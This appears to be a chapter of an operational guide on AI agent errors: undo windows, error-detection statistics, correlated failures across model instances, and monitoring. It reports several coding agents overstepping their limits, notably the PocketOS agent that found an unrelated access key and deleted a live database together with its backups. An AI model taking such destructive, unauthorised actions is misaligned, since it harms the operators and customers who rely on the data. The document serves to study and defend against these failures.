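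The remaining windows close after a fixed period. Hosting companies permanently delete data after a set number of hours, backups expire, and stock exchanges cancel mistaken trades only within a set time. These windows are the easiest to look up, but they run out whether or not anyone has noticed the mistake. If the shop keeps backups for seven days and finds a wrong product record nine days after the change, every backup contains the error. Some of the 2026 incidents took months to come to light, which is longer than many backups are kept.

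Several of these can apply to one action, and W ends at the earliest of them. An order placed at the wrong price can be cancelled for a fixed period of two hours before dispatch, but if the customer resells the item within ten minutes, cancelling after that harms someone else.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

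The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a mismatch in its login details. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the volume with a single call that took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

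Within ten minutes Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive. The deletion had taken nine seconds, so a faster response could not have stopped it, and recovering the data depended on whether a copy existed. On Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored the old backup and helped the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

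Crane and Railway both reported that the data was recovered, though many accounts of the case leave this out. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes the lost reservations and mentions no recovery, and Techzine reports that data from the past few months "could not be fully recovered". *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, says that Crane announced on the Sunday that the data was back, and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed it. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), says that the customer had "all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post by Crane, dated April 27, announcing the recovery, and describes the restoration as apparently complete.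 The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also notes that Railway helped to recover data.

The evidence better supports a full recovery two to three days after the deletion. Crane and Railway agree on this, although Crane had been publicly accusing Railway of failure a day earlier. Techzine's details closely match Crane's first post, which he wrote before the data came back. But none of these accounts compares the restored records with the lost ones, so only the two companies' statements support the claim that all the data was recovered.

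Crane and Cooper both say the restoration took 30 minutes, but that is measured from when the two men made contact. For the rental firms, the outage began on Friday afternoon and lasted through a weekend of manual work.

Railway recovered the data from off-site copies that it keeps in case a data center fails. Crane could neither see nor use those copies, so he had no time in which he could undo the loss himself, but with Railway's help he had at least two days. An operator should list only the time in which it can undo a change itself, unless the supplier has promised a longer period in writing.

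The time allowed for undoing a deletion also depended on how it was requested. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request directly to Railway's servers had none. Abdelwahab reports that Railway now applies the 48 hours to both methods and delays the deletion of backups as well. The two sides still disagree about whether customers could limit a key's permissions. Crane writes that they couldn't, while Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

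A deletion two months earlier ended in much the same way. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes using Anthropic's Claude Code to set up a website. The agent was supposed to remove some duplicate resources, but it was working from an old configuration file that described the live systems of his course platform, DataTalks.Club. At about 11 p.m. on February 26, it deleted those systems, along with two and a half years of students' work and all the snapshots he could see. Support staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), his hosting provider, found a snapshot he could not see and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) also reported the deletion and recovery.

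Grigorev had assumed that his backups would survive the loss of the database, and he had never fully tested a restoration. He now keeps copies outside the system that the agent managed. Every night a program builds a working database from the latest backup and runs a query on it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A daily test like this measures how long a change can still be undone, which he had previously only assumed. Hidden copies at the provider saved both men, but nothing similar saved the owner of the Antigravity drive.

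### What 695 incidents show

Individual cases cannot show which kinds of failure recur. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University searched two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, with 3,754 records in total. They looked for records that named any of 98 agent products, were already tagged as agentic, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the original news reports and kept 695 in which a deployed system had failed someone who used or encountered it.

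Two of the authors read the cases and grouped them into 12 kinds of failure, revising the definitions more than sixteen times. An incident could count as several kinds. They also recorded whether a person took part in each step (low autonomy, 453 cases) or the agent acted on its own between contacts with people (high autonomy, 242 cases). Many of the low-autonomy cases involved chatbots. Both authors independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed closely, especially on autonomy.

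In 60 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. Of these, 54 were at high autonomy, including PocketOS. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people, and 38 of these were at high autonomy. In one of the 38, a coding agent from the company Lovable reversed the logic of an access check, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw.

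PocketOS got its data back, so the 60 cases can't be read as a count of irreversible mistakes. Failures to repair the damage are a separate group of 42 incidents, split almost evenly between low and high autonomy. Neither collection records whether an outcome was reversible or how many steps an agent had taken since a person last gave it input, so the study can't show how long changes can typically be undone.

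Wang and colleagues warn that their counts cover publicly reported incidents and don't measure how often such failures happen. Severe cases, consumer products and English-language news are probably over-represented. A mistake that staff caught and reversed inside a company would rarely be reported, which makes reported failures look less reversible than failures in general. Errors that nobody found are missing, so the 152 leave out the worst cases of their kind. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, and the difference between 54 and 6 may partly reflect newer products and what journalists chose to cover.

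The search missed some cases. In a check of 280 records it had passed over, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the 2,495 unchecked records would contain about 205 more. None of the 23 involved a new kind of failure.

### Making the window longer

An operator who cannot shorten L can sometimes lengthen W by putting a holding period between the agent's decision and its final effect.

Delayed sending is the simplest version. The agent writes an email and the mail system holds it for an hour before delivery, so the time to undo it goes from zero to an hour. Correct emails are delayed too, which hardly matters for a newsletter but makes a login code useless.

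Delayed commit extends the idea to a whole task, so that its final effects happen together or not at all. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The system makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but holds the email until all the bookings have succeeded. If the flight fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email. In a test, the system released all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not have.

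This result depends on correct labels and on every action passing through the system. The PocketOS agent contacted Railway directly with a key it had found, and would have bypassed such a gate unless the gate also controlled its network access. Delayed commit has other drawbacks. The hotel sees the reservation before the cancellation and may charge a fee. The agent receives only a notice that its email is queued, so it can't use the reply in its next step. In *CoAgent*, agents that want to send mail or make a payment must wait until all agents ahead of them in the order have finished, which gives up some of the benefit of parallel work.

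Quarantine before deletion moves data out of use and erases it later, as Railway's 48-hour rule does. It requires extra storage equal to the amount deleted per day multiplied by the length of the hold, so a shop that deletes 10 gigabytes a day and waits 14 days stores an extra 140 gigabytes. Personal data also stays in the system after a customer asks for it to be removed, so the hold has to fit within any legal deadline for erasing it. The quarantine must cover the backups and every route to deletion, or an agent may delete data through a route it doesn't cover.

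Delayed settlement applies the same idea to money. The agent orders a payment, but the bank transfers nothing until the hold ends. Someone else usually bears the cost of the delay. If the shop pays suppliers $30,000 a day and holds each payment for two days, its suppliers are always waiting for an extra $60,000. Some may raise their prices or refuse to ship until they are paid.

A hold only postpones a mistake unless someone catches it. If nobody reads the waiting emails, the wrong ones go out an hour late. A hold needs less active checking if the people affected can see the mistake during the hold. When deleted data is quarantined, users notice it is missing and complain while it can still be recovered. Customers can't see a delayed email, so they can't point out the error, and the operator has to check for errors itself.

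People can't check everything. If the shop's agents write 200 emails an hour and a reader needs 30 seconds for each, one person can read 120 and the other 80 go out unread. Waghmare and Sufi used 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary agent tasks to estimate how often people would have to approve actions. Their software would have requested approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run, and only 119 of the 770 runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a request. A program can check every item against a simple rule, for example that no email may promise a price below cost. Mohammadi and colleagues leave a place for such a check just before the final commit, but their system doesn't judge whether an action is sensible, so without the check it would release an email with a wrong price.

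The hold should be longer than the 95th percentile of the operator's measured delays plus the time it takes to cancel. It also has to cover hours when nobody is working. The shop's one-hour hold is enough for a daytime delay of 45 minutes, but an email written at midnight leaves at one in the morning, seven hours before staff arrive. For payments and deletions, it is safer to require a completed check before release than to rely on a timer, because even 48 hours can be too short. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon. If a company with no weekend monitoring had put a 48-hour hold on such a deletion, the hold would have expired on Sunday, before anyone returned.

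## Calculating how many errors accumulate before the stop

An operator who has estimated the total delay, L, and the undo window, W, can calculate how many wrong actions will accumulate before the stop and how many of them will no longer be reversible by then. The calculation also requires the number of instances, N, the number of actions each instance takes per minute, r, and the share of those actions that are wrong, p.

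### From a rate to a total

Together the instances take N × r actions a minute, of which N × r × p are wrong. They carry on at that rate until the stop, L minutes after the first wrong action:

Total wrong actions = N × r × p × L

At the stop, the oldest error is L minutes old and the newest has only just taken effect. Errors older than W are past undoing, and they all date from the first L − W minutes. If L is shorter than W, there are none. The count is therefore:

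Irreversible wrong actions = N × r × p × (the larger of 0 and L − W)

Suppose a company uses 1,000 instances to update customer accounts, each making one update a minute. A faulty instruction makes 5 percent of the updates wrong, and the billing system sends an invoice an hour after each update. Someone stops the instances after 168 minutes. In symbols, N = 1,000, r = 1, p = 5 percent, L = 168 and W = 60. The instances make 50 wrong updates a minute, or 8,400 by the time they are stopped. The 5,400 made in the first 108 minutes have already produced wrong invoices. Staff can still correct the other 3,000 before their invoices go out.

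Only L comes from a real incident, OpenAI's September run, which involved one agent rather than a thousand. L is the sum of the rounded times OpenAI published. The other four values are round numbers for illustration. One action a minute is not far from Anthropic's average of one decision every 80 seconds, but the incident records provide no value for p.

Halving each input in turn gives these results:

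| Change | Wrong actions | Irreversible wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,400 | 5,400 |
| Half of N, r or p | 4,200 | 2,700 |
| Half the total delay (L = 84) | 4,200 | 1,200 |
| Half the undo window (W = 30) | 8,400 | 6,900 |

Halving the delay (L) prevents more irreversible errors than halving the number of instances (N), because it removes 84 of the 108 minutes by which the delay exceeds the window (W). If L is no more than twice W, halving L leaves no irreversible errors. If L is several days and W is an hour, halving L only roughly halves them, as halving N would.

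Shortening the delay by a minute or lengthening the window by a minute prevents 50 updates from becoming irreversible. Shortening the delay also leaves 50 fewer records to correct.

The formula assumes that corrections take no time. When the instances stop, 3,000 errors can still be reversed, but their windows close at 50 a minute, the rate at which the instances made them. A program that corrects at least 50 a minute, oldest first, reverses them all. A team that corrects 10 a minute reverses 600 in the hour before the last window closes, and the other 2,400 raise the irreversible total from 5,400 to 7,800.

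Errors can also cause further errors, for example when instances copy from records that other instances got wrong. If new errors start at 50 a minute and grow by 1 percent every minute, the total after 168 minutes is about 21,600, compared with 8,400 at a constant rate. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, a survey of methods for spotting changes in streams of data, name power grids and financial markets among the settings where the harm from delay may multiply in this way.

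### When the delay varies

Delays differ from one incident to the next, and so do windows. A simple model treats both as exponential, meaning that the event is equally likely in every minute, however long it has failed to happen. Suppose that it takes 3 hours on average to notice and stop a given error, and 1 hour on average for the error to become irreversible. In any short interval, the error is three times as likely to become irreversible as someone is to stop it. Detection therefore comes first only 25 percent of the time. The general rule is:

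Chance that detection comes first = mean window ÷ (mean window + mean delay)

Even when the average delay is shorter than the average window, detection can often come too late. With a mean delay of 30 minutes and a mean window of 60 minutes, detection comes in time 67 percent of the time. If both times were fixed, it would always come in time. Raising that share to 90 percent requires a mean delay below 7 minutes, and raising it to 99 percent requires a mean delay of about 36 seconds.

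The exponential model suits windows that close when an outsider happens to act, such as a customer spending a mistaken refund, but not windows of fixed length, such as a backup that expires on the seventh night. If the window is always 60 minutes and only the detection delay is exponential, with a mean of 3 hours, detection comes before the window closes 28 percent of the time.

This race concerns a single error, but in an incident with 1,000 instances, thousands of errors depend on the same stop. If it comes late, many of them become irreversible. Rare long delays can then account for nearly all the harm.

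If nineteen of the company's twenty incidents last 30 minutes each and one, which begins on a Friday evening, lasts 2,790 minutes (46.5 hours), the mean delay is still 168 minutes. The long incident leaves 50 × 2,730 = 136,500 irreversible errors, and the short ones leave none. That averages 6,825 per incident, compared with 5,400 if every delay had lasted exactly 168 minutes. The short delays don't offset the long one, because any delay that ends within the one-hour window counts as zero. Shortening the long incident by a tenth would prevent almost 14,000 irreversible errors, while halving the other nineteen would prevent none.

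Delays can also grow with the number of errors, because a burst of flags lengthens the wait for review. Suppose half of a company's incidents produce 5 wrong actions a minute and last 60 minutes, while the other half produce 95 a minute and last 276 minutes. The average rate is again 50 a minute and the average delay 168 minutes, but the mean number of wrong actions per incident is 13,260 rather than 8,400. Multiplying the average rate by the average delay underestimates the harm if incidents with higher error rates also take longer to stop.

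### How many actions it takes to notice a rise in errors

Detection takes time partly because agents make some mistakes on ordinary days, so a program that counts errors has to distinguish a real rise from a run of bad luck. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Work on it began in factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, where Walter Shewhart's charts raised an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside set limits. The charts were slow to reveal small changes because they ignored earlier measurements. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from one measurement to the next, a method now known as CUSUM, for cumulative sum.

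Suppose that the company's instances normally get 1 percent of their updates wrong, and the faulty instruction raises this to 5 percent. A program checks every update and keeps a score:

- A wrong update adds 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5, because wrong updates are five times as common after the rise.
- A correct update subtracts 0.041, because correct updates are slightly less common after the rise (95 percent instead of 99).
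- The score never goes below zero.

Each wrong update raises the score as much as 39 correct updates lower it. Normally there are about 99 correct updates for each wrong one, so the score keeps returning to zero. After the error rate rises, there are only about 19, so the score climbs.

The program raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes the choice of threshold as a trade-off between a "trigger-happy" rule, which raises too many false alarms, and a rule that avoids them so strenuously that it detects real changes late. Let γ be the average number of actions the operator wants between false alarms. A threshold of ln γ, the natural logarithm of γ, guarantees an average of at least γ. For one false alarm per million actions, the threshold is 13.8, which nine wrong updates in a row would exceed.

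The theory behind the method came from Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*. He judged each method by its average delay in the worst case and, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky recount, proved that when false alarms are very rare no method can do better than about:

Actions needed to notice the change = ln γ ÷ I

He also proved that CUSUM comes this close. I is the information per action, the average amount each action adds to the score after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to text from language models, explains the division by noting that an alarm that is wrong only once in γ observations requires ln γ units of evidence, and each observation supplies I units on average.

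For a rise from 1 to 5 percent, I is 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 = 0.0413. (Its closeness to the 0.041 for a correct update is a coincidence.) Dividing 13.8 by 0.0413 gives about 335 actions. At one action a minute per instance, one instance takes 5.6 hours to reach that number, and 1,000 instances take 20 seconds.

The size of the rise matters much more than the choice of threshold. With one false alarm per million actions, the formula gives:

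| Error rate rises from 1 percent to | Actions needed | Time with 1 instance | Time with 1,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 3,530 | 2.5 days | 3.5 minutes |
| 5 percent | 335 | 5.6 hours | 20 seconds |
| 10 percent | 96 | 1.6 hours | 6 seconds |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 56 actions in the 5 percent case. In a simulation with a different kind of data, Halme and Koivunen also found that the delay grew linearly with the logarithm of γ.

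Operators of many instances need a larger γ than they might expect, because it is measured in actions rather than hours. If each instance takes one action a minute, one false alarm per million actions means one in almost two years for a single instance, but one every 17 hours for 1,000 instances. To get one a month, the company would set γ at 43 million. Detection would then take about 426 actions, or 26 seconds, up from 20 seconds.

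The figure of 335 is an approximation that becomes more accurate as γ grows. CUSUM's average delay at this threshold is at most 411 actions, according to an upper bound in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), and 1,000 instances produce that many actions in 25 seconds.

#### What more instances do to each part of the delay

At an error rate of 5 percent, 335 actions include about 17 wrong ones. That number is the same for one instance and for 10,000, because more instances produce the evidence faster in the same proportion as they produce errors. The time from the alarm to the stop has no such compensation. If people take 153 minutes to review the alarm and halt the run, as in the September incident, the costs compare as follows:

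| Instances | Time to the alarm | Wrong actions before the alarm | Wrong actions from alarm to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 hours | 17 | 8 |
| 100 | 3.4 minutes | 17 | 765 |
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 17 | 7,650 |
| 10,000 | 2 seconds | 17 | 76,500 |

With a single instance, most errors occur before the alarm, while evidence is still building. With 1,000 instances, almost all occur while people are responding to the alarm, and each minute they take adds 50 wrong actions. In the running example, an alarm after 20 seconds instead of 15 minutes would reduce irreversible errors only from 5,400 to about 4,670.

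### Where the calculation is too optimistic

The 20-second figure depends on several favorable assumptions. One is that the error rate rises to 5 percent. The program's weights come from the expected error rates, so a score weighted for a rise to 5 percent works badly for smaller rises. If the true rate after the change is 2 percent, the score still falls on average, and the rise could go unnoticed for a very long time. To detect it, the company would need a second score weighted for 2 percent, and would have to accept a longer wait and more false alarms.

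The calculation also assumes that the fault affects every instance. If only 50 of the 1,000 receive the faulty instruction, the overall error rate rises from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. Even with weights set for exactly that rise, a single score for all instances needs about 73,000 actions to detect it. Those take 73 minutes, which is longer than the undo window. A separate score for the 50 affected instances needs the usual 335 actions and takes less than 7 minutes, but only if the company has grouped its instances by the instructions they receive. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) shows how the shortest possible detection delay depends on the fraction of data streams that change.

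Like any alarm for a change, CUSUM detects a rise in errors but misses the errors that occur in normal running. At the normal error rate of 1 percent, the company's 1,000 instances make 10 wrong updates a minute, or 14,400 a day, which is more than the 8,400 in the whole incident.

The standard theory treats the observations as independent of one another, which instances that share a cause may not be.

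The calculation's most important assumption is that the program can see each error as soon as an instance makes it. Real monitors are less accurate. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of developer documentation, warns that the company's monitoring can miss issues or flag legitimate activity, and that it reviews an agent's work asynchronously rather than as each action happens. Suppose that the company's monitor catches 60 percent of wrong updates and mistakenly flags 2 percent of correct ones. The share of flagged updates then rises from 2.6 to 4.9 percent, which is much harder to detect than a rise from 1 to 5 percent. Detection takes about 1,620 actions, nearly five times as many. With 1,000 instances that is still under two minutes, so a mediocre monitor adds little delay if it checks everything promptly.

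A delay before the error shows does much more damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Villanova University, traced where errors entered 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median delay before a visible symptom was 67 percent of the run. One agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A program that checked each of those turns for mistakes would have found little wrong, because the agent was only waiting for an answer.

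In 72 percent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged something in 31 percent of the runs, and none of the responses removed the error. One caveat is that an AI model, Claude, did the annotation. Another is that the sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered.

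Most of the runs were also short, typically 9 to 33 steps, and the same proportions may not hold for longer work. If they did, and 1,000 instances began eight-hour tasks together, more than five hours would typically pass between an error and its symptom. At 50 wrong actions a minute, the instances would make about 16,000 wrong actions in that time. Adding instances would not shorten the wait, because each one would still take hours to show its first visible symptom.

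## Judging whether many instances will make the same mistake

In the billing example, one faulty instruction reached all 1,000 instances, so they all began making errors at the same moment. An operator can't judge how likely such an event is from the average error rate, p. Instances that get 1 percent of updates wrong might make a few errors every day, or none for weeks and then hundreds within an hour, depending on what they have in common.

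### Shared causes

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a position paper on AI in software security, lists what two AI systems can share, including training data, base model, tools and prompts. Instances also share things they read and use while working, so an operator's list has to be longer.

| Shared cause | How one mistake becomes many | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Instances misread the same unusual case in the same way | Which instances run the same model, or models built from the same base |
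| Instructions | One wrong or ambiguous sentence reaches every instance | Who can edit the instructions, and how many instances receive an edit at once |
| Tools | A tool that returns a wrong result misleads every instance that uses it | Whether a second source can confirm the result |
| Credentials | One key with too much access lets every instance take the same harmful action | What each key permits, and which instances can find it |
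| Stale data or memory | Instances act on the same outdated record, or on a wrong conclusion that one of them saved | How old the data is, and which instances can write to shared memory |
| Messages between agents | One agent passes its error to others, which act on it | Which agents can reach each other, including by routes nobody planned |

An error in the instructions or in a data file affects every instance at once. An error in saved notes or messages spreads more gradually, so the number of wrong actions per minute grows. The ways an error can spread can be hard to list in advance, as with the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised. Access to a credential determines how many instances can make a mistake with it, though it doesn't cause the mistake. The key used to delete PocketOS's database was in an ordinary file, so any other instance with access to that file could have used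 it too.

For each row, the operator can ask how many instances would act wrongly if that one item were wrong.

### How correlation changes the arithmetic

Suppose a batch consists of 1,000 instances that each make one update. The pairwise correlation, c, measures how strongly the errors of two instances go together. At c = 0 the errors are independent, and at c = 1 either every instance errs or none does. If each instance has a p = 1 percent chance of erring and c = 0.1, then once one instance has erred, the chance that any other given instance has also erred is 10.9 percent instead of 1 percent.

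The average number of errors in a batch is n × p whatever the correlation, but the spread around that average depends heavily on c:

Variance of the number wrong = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Without the last bracket, this is the variance for independent errors. The bracket adds the effect of each instance's correlation with the n − 1 others. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For 1,000 instances and an error rate of 1 percent:

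| | Independent errors (c = 0) | Correlated errors (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per batch | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 32 |
| Batches with no errors | 1 in 23,000 | 65 percent |
| Batches with more than 100 errors | Practically none | About 1 in 40 |

The last two figures for correlated errors also assume that errors cluster according to a beta-binomial model, in which each batch has its own error rate, usually close to zero and occasionally high, and the instances err independently at that rate. Under this model, the 1 in 40 batches with more than 100 errors account for over 40 percent of all errors.

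A good record is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate. If errors were independent, an operator who saw five batches without an error, or 5,000 correct updates in a row, could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 0.06 percent. In the correlated case, five clean batches occur about 12 percent of the time even though the true rate is 1 percent. A batch of 1,000 correlated instances gives only about as much information about the error rate as ten independent ones (1,000 ÷ 100.9), and a batch of 2,000 gives hardly more. An operator learns more from new days and new kinds of cases than from more instances on the same day.

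Knowing c is not enough to predict how bad the worst day will be. Suppose a shared fault makes every instance err in about one batch in 1,000, and each instance otherwise errs independently 0.9 percent of the time. The average is still 10 errors per batch and c is still 0.1, but nearly every batch has around nine errors, and a batch with the shared fault has 1,000. At one batch a day, more than two-thirds of years would pass without a shared fault.

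An operator can estimate c by comparing the variance of past error counts with the variance that independent errors would produce. If a shared cause has never yet produced a failure, the estimate would be close to zero until the day every instance failed. The list of shared causes is then a better guide than the record, because it shows what could go wrong for every instance even if it never has.

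### One flaw or 170

Wang and colleagues report a reversed access check in more than 170 applications, which seems to be a clear example of one mistake made many times. The check was written by the agent of Lovable, whose product builds web applications from plain-language requests.

Press accounts describe two separate findings. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that tech entrepreneur Taimur Khan found the inverted check in a single application, a teaching tool, in February 2026. The tool gave anonymous visitors full access, blocked logged-in users and exposed 18,697 user records. The figure of 170 comes from a May 2025 study, which found that 170 of 1,645 sampled Lovable applications let anyone reach personal information. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* also lists the two findings separately.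 Wang and colleagues probably merged them, so the evidence places the inverted check in only one application.

The 170 applications are still a good example of a shared cause, but a different one. Lovable's applications run largely in the visitor's browser and store their data with an outside service, so the database needs its own rules about which records each person may read or change, known as row-level security. Without them, an attacker can bypass the web page and query the database directly. Matt Palmer reports that he and others found this weakness in March 2025. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), he blames a design that leaves security to whoever builds the application. The official vulnerability record, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), describes inadequate row-level security that let attackers read or write the data of generated sites without logging in. Lovable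 disputes the entry, arguing that each customer is responsible for protecting its own application's data.

The count alone doesn't show that the errors were correlated, because 1,645 applications that each had an independent 10 percent chance of the flaw would also include about 170 faulty ones. The evidence for a shared cause is that the faults were of one kind and followed from one design. If Lovable is right about who is responsible, each owner has to notice and fix the problem separately, even if the cause was shared.

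Changing tools may not remove the cause of a repeated mistake. OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026) summarizes research by the security firm RedAccess, which found more than 5,000 exposed applications built with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify, often by people without technical expertise. That inexperience could be a cause common to all four tools. In Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), Lovable and Base44 complain that RedAccess withheld the addresses they needed to check the finding, and Base44 says the owners of two of the applications had made them public on purpose.

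### Evidence that models err alike

Researchers can better separate the causes by giving many models the same task. Ghanem traces the idea that shared technology produces shared failures to a 2003 warning by Geer and colleagues about relying on one operating system, and to later work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organizations make decisions with the same algorithm.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more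 often, and so did more accurate models. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

This measure leaves out the questions that only one model got wrong, so it differs from c, but it does show how much an operator gains by comparing two models' answers. On the first leaderboard, comparing answers would have revealed a disagreement on only about 40 percent of the questions that both models missed.

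*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more two models agree than their accuracy alone would produce. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Both studies used multiple-choice tests, which offer only a few ways to be wrong, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A faulty answer key could also inflate the result, especially for strong models, because two models that gave the correct answer would count as sharing a mistake.

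#### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Studies of code come closer to what agents do. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch decision program, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed an initial screen. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

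Many of the programs had the same fault. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, although this one looks like a mistake in geometry. They tested a single specification and generated one program per configuration, so the numbers could differ for other tasks or on a second attempt.

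In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models on 224 programming problems. If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, by chance they would both fail one test on average. In about two-thirds of the pairs examined, the overlap was significantly larger than chance would produce. It was larger still on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. That would matter to operators, since trouble is likely to start with unusual inputs. However, the two results are not strictly comparable, because the overlap score rises with the number of tests and each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

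The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 of the programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. An operator who groups errors by their symptoms may therefore mistake one cause for several.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less alike, while Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found the opposite. These studies used different tasks and measures, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models of the time, partly because of cost. All four studies predate the models companies were deploying by autumn 2026, so an operator can't assume that a more capable model will make the problem better or worse.

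### Using different models

Running instances on different models reduces the number that a single model's fault can affect. Suppose the company splits its 1,000 instances equally between two models, each with a 1 percent error rate, and errors are independent between the models. With c still 0.1 within each model, the standard deviation of the number of errors falls from 32 to 22. If errors correlate at 0.05 between the two models, it falls only to 27. With ten independent models, it would fall to 10. The average stays at 10 errors in each case, but it rises if the added models are less accurate.

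Using different models does not protect against the other shared causes, such as the supplier's faulty file. Rewording the instructions for each instance also does little to help. In the code experiments, varying the prompt made almost no difference to how often programs failed together.

The operator can also have several models do the same task and accept the majority's answer, at several times the cost. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain they would have seen if the programs had failed independently. Voting among three programs achieved 27 percent of the possible gain when they came from the same model and 44 percent when they came from different models. The best pair of models reached 97 percent together, but the stronger of the two reached 98 percent alone.

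Ron and colleagues are more optimistic. In their experiment, the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that voted. One very poor program accounted for more than half of the 387, and the other two members of its group would usually outvote it. Voting removed the unusual errors, and 68 percent of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. The other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, almost as many as a single program with the common fault, so voting did little to reduce failures from that fault in those groups.

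#### A checker with the same blind spot

One model can act while another checks its work. The usual estimate of how often an error gets through multiplies the agent's error rate by the checker's miss rate. Ghanem points out that this is correct only if the two fail independently. Otherwise, the estimate must also include the covariance of their failures. This is positive when the cases that are hard for the agent are also hard for the checker, so the usual estimate is too low.

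Suppose that 90 percent of updates are easy. The agent makes errors on 0.2 percent of these, and the checker misses 5 percent of those errors. On the hard 10 percent, the agent makes errors on 8.2 percent of updates, and the checker misses 60 percent of them. Overall, the agent makes errors on 1 percent of updates. If those errors were spread evenly over all updates, the checker would miss 10.5 percent of them. Multiplying the two rates gives about one undetected error per 1,000 updates. The true figure is about five, because most of the agent's errors are on the hard updates, where the checker misses a larger share.

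An operator who tests a checker by planting errors at random would find that it misses 10.5 percent of them, but it misses half of the agent's own errors. Ghanem proposes dividing the second rate by the first. The ratio here is 4.8, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the two models err independently. Measuring the second rate requires thoroughly examining a sample of the agent's work, including work the checker approved. The operator should repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

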